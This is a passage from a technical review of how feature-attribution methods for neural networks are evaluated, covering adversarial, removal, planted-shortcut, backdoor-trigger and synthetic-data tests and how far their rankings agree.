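| Fall in score if set to zero | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Smallest change that brings the score to zero | 2.6/3 = 0.87 | 2.6/1 = 2.6 |

Removal ranks the second feature highest, while the adversarial test ranks the first feature highest. Both rankings are correct because removal measures how much a feature's current value contributes to the score, and the adversarial test measures how strongly the score responds when that value changes. A rejected loan applicant might want to know both which fact counted most against them and which one they could change slightly to get a different decision.

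In a linear model, the choice of features affects the size of the smallest change only through their weights, which are also the gradients, so the features with the largest absolute gradients always do best. Gradient times input gives scores of 0.6 and 2.0 here, so it matches removal but fails the adversarial test. Deep networks often behave roughly like linear models for small changes around a given input, so the test should tend to favour gradient-like attributions there too.

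The result also depends on the units. If the first feature is measured in units a tenth as large, its value becomes 2 and its weight 0.3. Removing it still lowers the score by 0.6, but the smallest change becomes 2.6/0.3 = 8.7, and the adversarial ranking reverses. Unlike pixels, a person's age and income don't share a natural scale.

### Gradient-like methods do well in practice

Yin and colleagues tested BERT and a BiLSTM (an LSTM that reads text in both directions) on three datasets with two classes each. They used 200 test texts from each dataset and averaged the results over models trained from three random seeds. They also introduced VaPGD, an attribution method that runs PGD on the whole text and scores each token by how far its embedding moved. With a single step, VaPGD ranks tokens in the same order as plain gradients.

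VaPGD had the best sensitivity for both models on all three datasets, and plain gradients came second in five of the six cases. VaPGD's result is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the sensitivity test uses the same kind of search as VaPGD. The table shows the results for Yelp reviews, where higher comprehensiveness and lower sensitivity are better.

| Attribution | BERT: comprehensiveness | BERT: sensitivity | BiLSTM: comprehensiveness | BiLSTM: sensitivity |
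|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.166 | 1.641 | 0.035 | 14.242 |
| Plain gradient | 0.273 | 1.034 | 0.139 | 9.438 |
| Gradient times input | 0.240 | 1.363 | 0.610 | 11.719 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.480 | 1.135 | 0.750 | 11.725 |
| LIME | 0.511 | 1.260 | 0.378 | 12.504 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.417 | 1.350 | 0.780 | 12.394 |
| VaPGD | 0.285 | 1.022 | 0.166 | 8.943 |

With the BiLSTM, integrated gradients had the best comprehensiveness and VaPGD had the best sensitivity. Both methods beat random on both tests, but which one is better depends on the test. The sensitivity scores for the two models aren't comparable because their embeddings have different scales.

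The removal and adversarial tests disagree partly because of words that count against the prediction. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, a text classified as positive contains the word "hate". Deleting "hate" barely affects the prediction, so highlighting it doesn't improve comprehensiveness. But making its embedding more negative could flip the prediction, so highlighting it improves sensitivity. Plain gradients and VaPGD ignore whether a word supports or opposes the prediction, so they suit the adversarial test better than the removal test.

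Hsieh and colleagues found a similar pattern in images. When they changed the highlighted pixels of ImageNet photographs, plain gradients scored 45.53 and integrated gradients 46.28, where lower is better. Random highlights scored 56.11, better than leave-one-out at 58.46 and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, at 60.02. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that plain gradients did well because they don't depend on a reference value. A more direct explanation, based on the linear case, is that the test rewards large gradients.

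### A check on a grammar parser

Removing words is especially disruptive for a dependency parser, a model that works out which words in a sentence depend on which others. In "I saw a cat with a telescope", the parser should link "with" to "saw". If "a telescope" becomes "a tail", it should link "with" to "cat". Deleting a word can change the sentence's whole structure, which makes it hard to tell whether the word mattered to this one link.

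Yin and colleagues used 100 sentences with this ambiguity. The parser's outputs were about 95% similar to the originals after adversarial changes, compared with about 80% after removal, so the adversarial test interferes less with the rest of the parse. This is partly because it is designed to find the smallest change that alters one decision. The higher similarity doesn't show that the changed embeddings are on-distribution.

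The parser also provides a partial check on the attributions, because nouns such as "telescope" supply the information needed to resolve the ambiguity. Plain gradients and VaPGD tended to rank these nouns near the top. They also had the best sensitivity scores, 3.37 and 3.36, compared with 10.93 for the random baseline. LIME had the best comprehensiveness score, 0.195, compared with 0.157 for VaPGD and 0.051 for the random baseline.

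### Do attributions stay the same when the prediction does?

Yin and colleagues propose a second test, called stability, which changes the input to see whether the attribution changes. They replace up to four words with synonyms, as long as the model's confidence moves by no more than 0.1 for BERT or 0.2 for the BiLSTM. Of the versions they try, they use the one that changes the attribution's ranking most. The score is the rank correlation between the old and new attributions, so a higher score means a more stable attribution.

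For BERT on SST-2 film reviews, VaPGD scored 0.853, plain gradients 0.850, integrated gradients 0.729 and LIME 0.458. LIME scored only 0.002 on Yelp. LIME uses random samples, so some of this instability might occur even if the text stayed the same.

A low score may be caused by the model rather than the attribution method. The model could reach the same confidence by relying on different words, in which case a faithful attribution should change. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that explaining a low score requires further analysis of the model or the attribution method.

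The synonyms can also change the meaning. In one business article, the search replaced "general motors" with "comprehensive motors" and "billion" with "trillion". The model's confidence did not change, but the rank correlation for the attribution method DeepLIFT was only 0.317. It isn't obvious that a faithful attribution should stay the same after such edits.

A high score isn't enough either, because a method that always ranked words in order of appearance would be perfectly stable under one-for-one replacements but reveal nothing about the model.

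### Copying adversarial values into highlighted regions

Other tests attack the whole input once and then use parts of the result. In *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024) slightly alter every pixel of an image in the direction that increases the model's error. They then restore the original pixels in the order of importance given by the attribution map and record how quickly the model's confidence returns. SmoothGrad ranked first among the 16 attribution methods they compared across 15 combinations of dataset and architecture.

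*AIM* (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) uses PGD to make an adversarial copy of the input, then copies its values into the original one region at a time. It does this twice, starting once with the most relevant features and once with the least relevant. If the attribution is good, accuracy should fall faster the first time, so the score is the average gap between the two accuracy curves. Each input needs only one attack, which the tester can reuse for every attribution method.

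They compared AIM with replacement by zeros and with a version of ROAD's blended fill adapted to sound and EEG recordings of brain activity. They measured consistency by how similarly the two removal orders ranked the attribution methods. AIM was the most consistent in 30 of 48 settings, compared with 10 for the blended fill and 8 for zeros. On ImageNet, however, the blended fill was more consistent than AIM for all three models, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.82 compared with 0.49 to 0.61.

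Random attributions are another check, because the gap between their two curves should be zero. The table shows the average gaps for audio spectrograms, which are images of how a sound's frequencies change over time.

| Attribution | AIM | Blended fill | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.001 | 0.088 | 0.002 |
| Gradient, with sign | 0.003 | 0.657 | 0.267 |
| Gradient, ignoring sign | 0.427 | 0.367 | 0.228 |
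| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.426 | 0.362 | 0.242 |

AIM and zeros both pass the random check here. More strikingly, signed gradients in the second row do no better than random under AIM but have the largest gap of the four under the blended fill.

The linear model suggests why. If an attack moves each feature by up to $\eta$ in the harmful direction, copying the attacked values of a set $S$ lowers the score by

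$$\eta \sum_{i \in S} |w_i|$$

Changing a feature with a weight of −3 therefore does as much damage as changing one with a weight of 3. A signed ranking puts the feature with the negative weight last and the other first, so both ends of the ranking contain vulnerable features and the two curves fall together. AIM's result shows that the ranking is a poor guide to vulnerability, but signed gradients may still correctly describe the direction of each feature's influence. However, signed gradients had the largest gap under AIM when the features were EEG frequencies.

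Hsieh, Fang and Wei caution that a consistent test can still be biased. For example, a test that always favoured large gradients could be very consistent. They also haven't tried AIM on language models or transformers.

Copying only part of an attack is also a problem because attack algorithms choose changes to all the pixels together, and some of those changes may work only in combination. *EvalAttAI* makes this objection to c-Eval, an earlier test that attacks only the most important pixels. The objection also applies to AIM, but Yin and colleagues avoid it by running a new search for each highlight.

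*EvalAttAI* instead adds a scaled copy of the attribution to the whole image and measures the fall in accuracy. Its researchers expected plain gradients to be the most faithful because they come directly from the model, and they did perform best. But the test, like GOAR, moves the whole image along the attribution, so it was likely to favour gradients anyway.

### Changing the rest of a graph

Graphs pose a different problem because an edge is either present or absent, so no change can be smaller than one edge. Removing a single bond can turn a valid molecule into an impossible one. *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test called OAR to deal with this problem.

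OAR grew out of an adversarial measure, the smallest number of edges outside the explanation that must be added or deleted to flip the prediction. This number is hard to find and may not exist if the explanation already contains everything that matters. OAR therefore keeps the explanation fixed, randomly changes the rest of the graph many times, and compares the model's average confidence with its original confidence. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) points out that this makes OAR a test with random perturbations, not an adversarial attack.

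The average gives less weight to unusual graphs. To identify these, Fang and colleagues train a second model to compress and reconstruct real graphs, and they assume that a graph it reconstructs poorly is off-distribution. Suppose three altered molecules give confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.20, and the third is chemically impossible. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the average is 0.81, compared with 0.65 with equal weights.

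To check OAR, Fang and colleagues ranked six explanation methods by recall, the share of known relevant edges that each method found. Across four datasets, OAR put 93% to 100% of the pairs of methods in the same order as recall did. The figure was 33% to 73% for ordinary removal and 20% to 73% for a test that filled in the missing parts with a generative model. Guessing would give about 50%. However, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the known edges may not be exactly the ones the model used.

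OAR took between 1.2 and 1.8 milliseconds per graph, compared with 0.10 to 0.15 for removal. A simpler version, SimOAR, leaves out the second model and limits the number of edges changed. It took 0.65 to 1.03 milliseconds and agreed with recall on 80% to 93% of pairs. Fang and colleagues recommend it over the full version for most uses, partly because it doesn't require users to trust another opaque model.

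### Do attributions change when an attack changes the prediction?

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, reverse the logic of the stability test. They argue that if a small edit changes a model's prediction, the model's reasoning must have changed, so a faithful attribution should change too. They edited texts in three ways: replacing words with similar ones, misspelling words, and changing details such as names and places. They kept only edited texts for which the model was at least 70% confident in its new prediction.

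They chose attacks that don't use gradients. An attack guided by gradients could favour or penalise attribution methods that use gradients too, which is also a concern for Yin and colleagues' test and for AIM. The score is

$$d = \frac{1-\tau}{2}$$

where $\tau$ is the rank correlation between the attributions before and after the attack. Identical rankings score 0, reversed rankings score 1 and unrelated rankings score about 0.5. Higher is supposed to be better.

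For BERT on SST-2 with word replacements, LIME scored 0.74, SHAP 0.71, integrated gradients 0.53 and plain gradients 0.17. When Manna and Sett multiplied the gradient scores by the input values, plain gradients rose to 0.66 and integrated gradients to 0.76. They conclude that plain and integrated gradients aren't sensitive enough.

These scores are hard to interpret. Manna and Sett don't report a random baseline, but random rankings would score about 0.5, roughly the same as integrated gradients and far above plain gradients. Scores well above 0.5 mean the ranking has largely reversed, which can happen even if the model relies on the same words as before.

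Suppose a film review contains "good", which supports "positive", and "slow", which supports "negative". When the prediction is "positive", a signed attribution gives "good" a high score and "slow" a low one. If a misspelling elsewhere changes the prediction to "negative", the scores measure support for that class instead, so "slow" gets the high score and "good" the low one. With only two classes, every score changes sign even if each word's influence stays the same, whereas an attribution that ignores signs would not change.

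Part of the gap may therefore come from differences in how the methods treat signs. Consistent with this, every method except plain gradients scored lower on the four-class AG News dataset, where the new class isn't simply the opposite of the old one.

Manna and Sett present passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for an attribution to be faithful. Even calling it necessary may be too strong, because a prediction near the decision boundary can flip without much change in what the model relies on. The test works better as a warning sign, since an attribution that stays the same after the prediction flips does not explain the flip.

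### Small changes can still be off-distribution

A small adversarial change can leave an input close to a real one but still unlike anything in the training data. A slightly altered embedding, for example, corresponds to no word in the vocabulary, so the model would never receive it in normal use. Supporters of adversarial tests, including Nieradzik and colleagues in their work on images, argue that small changes keep inputs close to the original data. Yin and colleagues add that their test preserves sentence structure.

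The attack also searches specifically for inputs on which the model behaves badly. These weaknesses may differ between copies of a model trained from different random seeds, which is the concern Hase and colleagues raised about masking.

Hsieh and colleagues recognise part of the problem, as they suspect that SHAP did well on one removal test because it had found "adversarial artifacts", features that are easy to exploit but have no clear meaning. Their own test searches for exploitable features directly, so it should be at least as vulnerable to these artifacts. They reply that the regions their method highlights still look meaningful, but this is evidence that the explanations are plausible rather than faithful to the model.

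The smallest successful change may also not be small. On Yelp reviews with the BiLSTM, it was about 60% larger for random highlights than for VaPGD's. The test therefore alters inputs most for the worst attributions, whereas infidelity uses the same disturbances for every attribution.

Attacks that use real words can still produce texts unlike those the model was trained on. Manna and Sett's 70% confidence threshold is meant to exclude strange texts, but a model can be confident about such texts too. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) notes that even tests that try to make natural-looking changes can't guarantee that the changed inputs are on-distribution.

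This objection matters less when someone wants to know about the weakness itself. For example, a security engineer can use the task model directly to find which part of an image an attacker could exploit. But when someone wants to know which words led to a classification, a small $\epsilon_R$ shows only that the model is sensitive to changes in those words. Training on adversarial examples would make such inputs more familiar to the model, but it would also produce a different model from the one that needs explaining.

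## Do the tests agree, and how can a test itself be checked?

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a neural network trained on real data, so researchers can't check a test of attributions against the right answers. Comparing two tests doesn't show whether either is valid, because they may disagree without either being wrong. Even for a linear model with two features, a removal test and an adversarial test can rank the features in opposite orders. Researchers therefore check tests indirectly, by giving them attributions that contain no information, planting cues that a model has to use, or looking for ways to raise a score without improving the explanation.

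### Attributions that contain no information

Random attributions should score worse than any attribution that reflects the model, but some tests fail this check. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, applied attribution methods to a RoBERTa classifier of film-review sentences and scored the results on six tests. One test deletes every word, puts the words back from least to most important, and measures how steadily the model's confidence rises. On this test, random attributions scored 0.599, higher than every real method, and LIME scored lowest, at 0.342.

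With a good attribution, the important words return last, so confidence probably stays almost flat until then, and small fluctuations determine most of the score. In a random order, important words return throughout, so confidence rises more steadily. Zhou and Shah conclude that the test is fundamentally flawed.

Other tests give almost every attribution the same score. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on models that classify documents, label the words in them or answer questions about them. One of its tests, monotonicity, gives a score of 1 if the output changes in the right direction at every step and 0 otherwise. Most scores were 0 because a single small fluctuation is enough to fail. Another test, infidelity, gave nearly identical scores to all the methods except two based on attention. Saifullah and colleagues consider both tests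 unsuitable for these models.

A sound test must pass the random check, but passing doesn't show that the test is sound. A test that gives scattered random pixels a low score may still give a high score to an edge detector or a random rectangle, which also ignore the model.

### Agreement between removal orders

A good attribution should do well whether the tester removes the most relevant features first (MoRF) or the least relevant first (LeRF). Different rankings of attribution methods under the two orders are a warning sign about the test, but matching rankings may only reflect a bias that both orders share.

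Suppose a classifier relies on a black patch and a bright patch but ignores a grey background. The tester removes each part by painting it black. Painting the black patch black changes nothing, while removing the bright patch lowers confidence from 0.9 to 0.5. The table shows the average confidence over the three removals.

| Ranking, most important first | MoRF (lower is better) | LeRF (higher is better) |
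|---|---|---|
| Black patch, bright patch, background | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Bright patch, background, black patch | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The second ranking scores better under both orders, although a patch that the model relies on comes last in it. The tests agree because they use the same replacement colour.

Gevaert and colleagues found that MoRF and LeRF scores were so closely related that they recommend running only one of the two tests. They checked whether the two scores for a single attribution method rise and fall together across images. Rong and colleagues instead compared rankings of different methods, and found near-zero correlations for some replacements. Both results can be true because two tests can agree on which images are easy to explain but disagree on which method explains them best.

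### Planted shortcuts in text

A stronger check is to build a model that relies on known input features. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) does this with text classifiers.

1. Invent tokens that appear nowhere in the dataset and choose a rule that links them to the label.
2. Copy some texts, insert the tokens at random positions, and label the copies according to the rule. The copies make the dataset 20% larger.
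3. Train one model on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
4. Test both models on new texts labelled by the rule. The first should be right almost every time and the second only half the time.
5. Calculate attributions for the first model and check whether the planted tokens come out on top.

They used three rules. In the simplest, a single token determines the label. In the second, that token counts only if another token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label. For the two-token rules, they also added single tokens to ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone did not predict the label and was not unusual.

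The models trained on the enlarged datasets were right at least 99.7% of the time on texts labelled by the rule, while the other models were right 50% of the time. This is strong evidence that the models trained on the enlarged datasets used the planted tokens, since nothing else in those texts predicts the label. Their accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 points on average.

The table gives precision for SST-2 film reviews. With one planted token, precision is how often that token ranks first. With two, it is the average share of the planted tokens that rank in the top two.

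| Attribution | BERT: one token | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one token | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The first two rows of the table use the same gradients but combine them differently. Each token's gradient is a vector with one value for each number in the token's embedding, and the tester can take either the length of that vector or the mean of its values. For BERT, the best method in the table and one of the worst differ only in this choice.

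Bastings and colleagues used these results to judge attribution methods, not tests. A test could be checked by running it on the same models and seeing whether it gives better scores to the methods that find the planted tokens. Zhou and Shah's experiments come close to this. On their ordinary model, plain gradients had the worst comprehensiveness of any real method, 0.327 against 0.612 for SHAP. On a model trained with planted sentences in both classes, plain gradients did better than SHAP, with a precision of 0.70 against 0.61. The removal test may therefore underrate gradients, although the two results come from different models.

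The main objection to planted cues is that they are unusually simple. One or two tokens determine the label, whereas real evidence is often weak and spread over many words. Bastings and colleagues' results show that success on one planted cue may not carry over even to another planted cue. For the LSTM, gradient times input always found the single token in long IMDB reviews, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the token affected the label only if another token was also present. A test that gives the right answer for a planted cue may therefore still fail on ordinary inputs.

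### Backdoors in images

A similar check for image models uses a backdoor, a hidden rule trained into the model. An attacker adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and relabels them as a chosen class. The trained model handles ordinary images normally but predicts that class when the trigger is present.

*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) uses an attribution method to explain why a model assigns an image with the trigger to the attacker's class. It then restores the highest-scoring pixels to their values in the clean image. If those pixels contain the trigger, the model should return to the correct class. Because the tester has the clean image, they don't have to guess the replacement values.

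They report how often the model still predicts the attacker's class, what share of the trigger's pixels the attribution highlighted, and how the model's raw scores for the attacker's class and the correct class change. Suppose the trigger raises the attacker's class score from 1 to 11 and lowers the correct class score from 10 to 4. After the repair, the scores are 3 and 7. Then (3 − 1)/(11 − 1) = 20% of the attacker's gain remains, and (7 − 4)/(10 − 4) = 50% of the correct class's loss has been restored. Measuring both guards against attributions that lower the attacker's score without restoring the correct class's score, as an adversarial perturbation might.

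The benchmark covers nine methods on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs. When the trigger was a half-transparent watermark, gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10 and methods related to integrated gradients did best on traffic signs. Both groups generally beat Grad-CAM and FullGrad, which produce coarser maps. When the trigger was nearly invisible and differed from image to image, the coarser methods were competitive. All nine methods were better at suppressing the attacker's class than at restoring the correct one.

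The ranking therefore depends on the kind of trigger, so the objection to planted words applies here too. The repaired images may also be unfamiliar to the model, because it was trained on images with the whole trigger or none of it, and a partial repair leaves a fragment. Yang and colleagues accept that some distribution shift remains but argue that it is small. Counting the trigger pixels that the attribution found avoids this problem because it doesn't involve running the model on repaired images.

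### Artificial data with calculated answers

Another option is to generate all the data, as in the 16-feature dataset used to argue for ROAR (remove and retrain). Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, draw features from a known distribution, so they can calculate a model's average output whichever features are unknown. This gives exact Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every possible set of other features.

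They then compared attributions with these values and with the results of several tests. In the table, "Shapley" is the correlation between the attributions and the exact values. Higher is better in every column except infidelity. The first three columns are for a neural network trained on artificial data, and the last two are for a decision tree trained on a simulated version of a wine-quality dataset. SHAPR is a version of SHAP for correlated features, and MAPLE and breakDown are other attribution methods.

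| Attribution | Network: Shapley | Network: ROAR | Network: infidelity | Wine: Shapley | Wine: ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.465 | 0.036 | 0.945 | 0.549 |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.455 | 0.050 | 0.825 | 0.780 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.432 | 0.053 | 0.745 | 0.738 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.432 | 0.019 | 0.685 | 0.818 |
| Random | 0.004 | 0.380 | 0.114 | 0.004 | 0.698 |
| L2X | −0.014 | 0.365 | 0.025 | −0.108 | 0.664 |
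| breakDown | −0.127 | 0.329 | 0.126 | −0.064 | 0.625 |

For the network, ROAR ranks the methods in the same order as the Shapley values, apart from a tie. For the wine model, it ranks SHAPR last, well below random, although SHAPR is closest to the exact values. The rank correlation between the two columns falls from almost 1 for the network to about 0.11 for the wine model. Infidelity may be wrong in a different way, because it ranks L2X second for the network although L2X's scores are unrelated to the Shapley values.

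Shapley values are exact, but they measure only one kind of importance. A common way of calculating them also gives credit to features that the model ignores, if those features are correlated with ones it uses. Liu and colleagues recommend a different calculation for explaining why a model refused a loan. A test that disagrees with Shapley values may therefore be measuring something else. This defense is weaker for ROAR's result for SHAPR, because an attribution with so much information about the model should at least score better than random numbers.

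### Searching for the highest score

Zhou and Shah ask why anyone who trusts a removal test would use a separate attribution method instead of searching for the attribution that scores best on the test. They did this search for comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaging each score over every number of removed or kept words.

The sentences average 19 words, and 19 words can be ranked in about 120 quadrillion ways. Beam search makes the problem manageable. It tries each word in first place, keeps the 100 best partial rankings, tries each remaining word in second place, and continues until it has ranked every word. Its rankings scored 0.740 on comprehensiveness and 0.020 on sufficiency, compared with 0.682 and 0.033 for LIME, the next best method. Beam search took 4.37 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME.

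Some tests require no search. If a test measures how well the scores match the effect of deleting each word separately, leave-one-out gets a perfect result by definition. Conversely, anyone can turn an attribution method into a test by measuring how far other attributions are from its own. Zhou and Shah conclude that a test and a definition of importance are two forms of the same thing.

The search might exploit quirks of the score or the model, and Zhou and Shah tried to check this in several ways. Flipping the prediction required removing 25.2% of the words when beam search ranked them and 28.1% when LIME did. When they added noise to the rankings, beam search's comprehensiveness fell slightly faster than that of other methods but stayed the highest. But these checks also delete words, so they can't rule out a weakness that all deletion tests share.

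Planted cues are a more independent check, but they gave mixed results. When Zhou and Shah added a sentence to the texts of only one class, beam search had the best precision, 0.92, compared with 0.84 for LIME. When they added sentences to both classes, beam search's precision was 0.67, below LIME's 0.72. The training data may explain the difference. In the first case, deleting the sentence leaves a text like those in the other class. In the second case, every training text contained a planted sentence, so a text without one is off-distribution.

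Searching for the best score is therefore a legitimate way to find the words whose deletion changes this model's output most. But it shows that the model relied on those words for its prediction only if the shortened texts are also reasonably similar to the model's training data. Otherwise, as Hase and colleagues argue, a high score may be easy to find only because the shortened texts are unlike that data.

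### Changing the model to raise its score

A developer can raise scores by changing the model instead of searching for better attributions. The detector that Hsia and colleagues trained to recognise altered texts can raise both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

Let $c$ be the model's confidence on the full text. If the modified model gives a confidence of 0 whenever the highlighted words are missing, comprehensiveness is $c$. If it gives 1 whenever only the highlighted words remain, sufficiency is $c-1$. Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency is then $c-(c-1)=1$, the highest possible value. The table shows how close the scores came to these values on the yes-or-no questions in BoolQ.

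| Highlighted words | Detector accuracy | Difference before | Difference after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.8% | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 99.3% | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| Random | 92.2% | −0.05 | 0.77 |
| Attention | 91.8% | 0.04 | 0.75 |

Random highlights on the modified model scored far better than any method did on the original. Scores came closer to the maximum when the detector was more accurate, because the manipulation depends on telling altered texts from ordinary ones. If altered texts looked exactly like ordinary ones, a developer could not change the model's output for them without also changing its ordinary predictions. Keeping inputs on-distribution therefore makes this kind of manipulation harder, and it also makes scores from unmanipulated models easier to interpret.

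It doesn't prevent every kind. EVAL-X is a separate evaluator trained on randomly masked inputs, which is supposed to prepare it for missing words. Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of it from different random seeds and searched for words that made most of them predict the same label as the task model. With 100 tokens highlighted this way, the real EVAL-X was right 91.0% of the time, close to the task model's 92.5% on whole reviews. The search never checked whether the task model had used those words. Optimising the score is a form of cheating here, because the score comes from a model other than the one being explained.

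### How closely the tests agree

Gevaert and colleagues compared 14 attribution methods on eight image datasets and found low correlations between most pairs of tests. They then changed only what replaced the removed pixels, using the dataset average, a blur or random noise. On ImageNet, versions of the MoRF removal test correlated with each other at 0.75 to 0.87. For tests that add pixels to a blank image, the range was 0.54 to 0.89. Versions of the same test agreed much better than different tests usually did, which suggests that the tests measure different things.

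The replacement value can still matter when versions of a test correlate highly, because those correlations describe scores across images, not the ranking of attribution methods. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that this ranking is highly sensitive to the replacement value, whether the tester deletes or inserts pixels.

Many tests also rank the methods inconsistently from one image to the next. Gevaert and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's $\alpha$, which is 1 if a test ranks the methods identically for every image and 0 if the rankings agree no better than chance. Most tests had fairly low values, and the researchers discarded any test below 0.3 in their worked example for ImageNet. Two tests this inconsistent would correlate only weakly even if they measured the same thing.

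More recent comparisons find that the tests agree better, though not always independently. Saifullah and colleagues ran 17 measures on four models and eight document datasets. Five of the faithfulness tests, including sufficiency and two based on removal curves, ranked the attribution methods similarly, and occlusion did best overall. However, every test that needed a replacement value used the same values as the attribution methods, including occlusion, so the agreement may partly reflect that shared choice, as in the example of the black patch.

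Pooling results can also exaggerate agreement between tests. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes a test that builds a simple predictor from a method's attributions and measures how well it matches the original model on new data. The paper compares this test with faithfulness correlation, an older test that removes random groups of features and checks whether the output changes in line with their total score. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.628 across all datasets and models, but 0.452 within a single dataset and model, which is where someone would choose a method. Some datasets probably produce high scores on both tests regardless of the method, which raises the pooled figure.

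### Error or a different question

Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different tests and reporting where they disagree. Interpreting a disagreement also requires knowing its source, and Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three possible ones. People may mean different things by faithfulness, agree on the meaning but test different claims about the model, or test the same claim with different amounts of error.

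Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight tests in a common form that states which inputs each test compares, what result counts in the attribution's favour, and how the results are combined. The tests fell into three groups. One group checks whether the scores predict changes in the output, another whether disturbing the highlighted features changes the output, and the third whether those features are enough to preserve it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the tests mostly disagree because they check different claims. Their comparison leaves out ROAR, which changes the model as well as the input.

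Their analysis covers the definitions of the tests, so it can't show how much error a particular experiment contains. One way to estimate this error is to keep the claim fixed and vary a detail that should not matter, such as the random seed or the shade of grey. Any change in the ranking is error. By this standard, the MRI study in which black patches made every method look random shows error. When a method scores well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, the disagreement is not necessarily error, because the method may have found one of two redundant phrases.

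Changing the replacement value can change the question a test answers, or it can be an arbitrary choice that shouldn't affect the result, as Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge. They examine a bank's proposal to derive the reasons for refusing a loan by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile. The question is why this person was refused when that one was approved, so choosing another profile changes the question. A tester who paints pixels black instead of grey usually isn't asking a different question, so a ranking that changes with the colour is unreliable.
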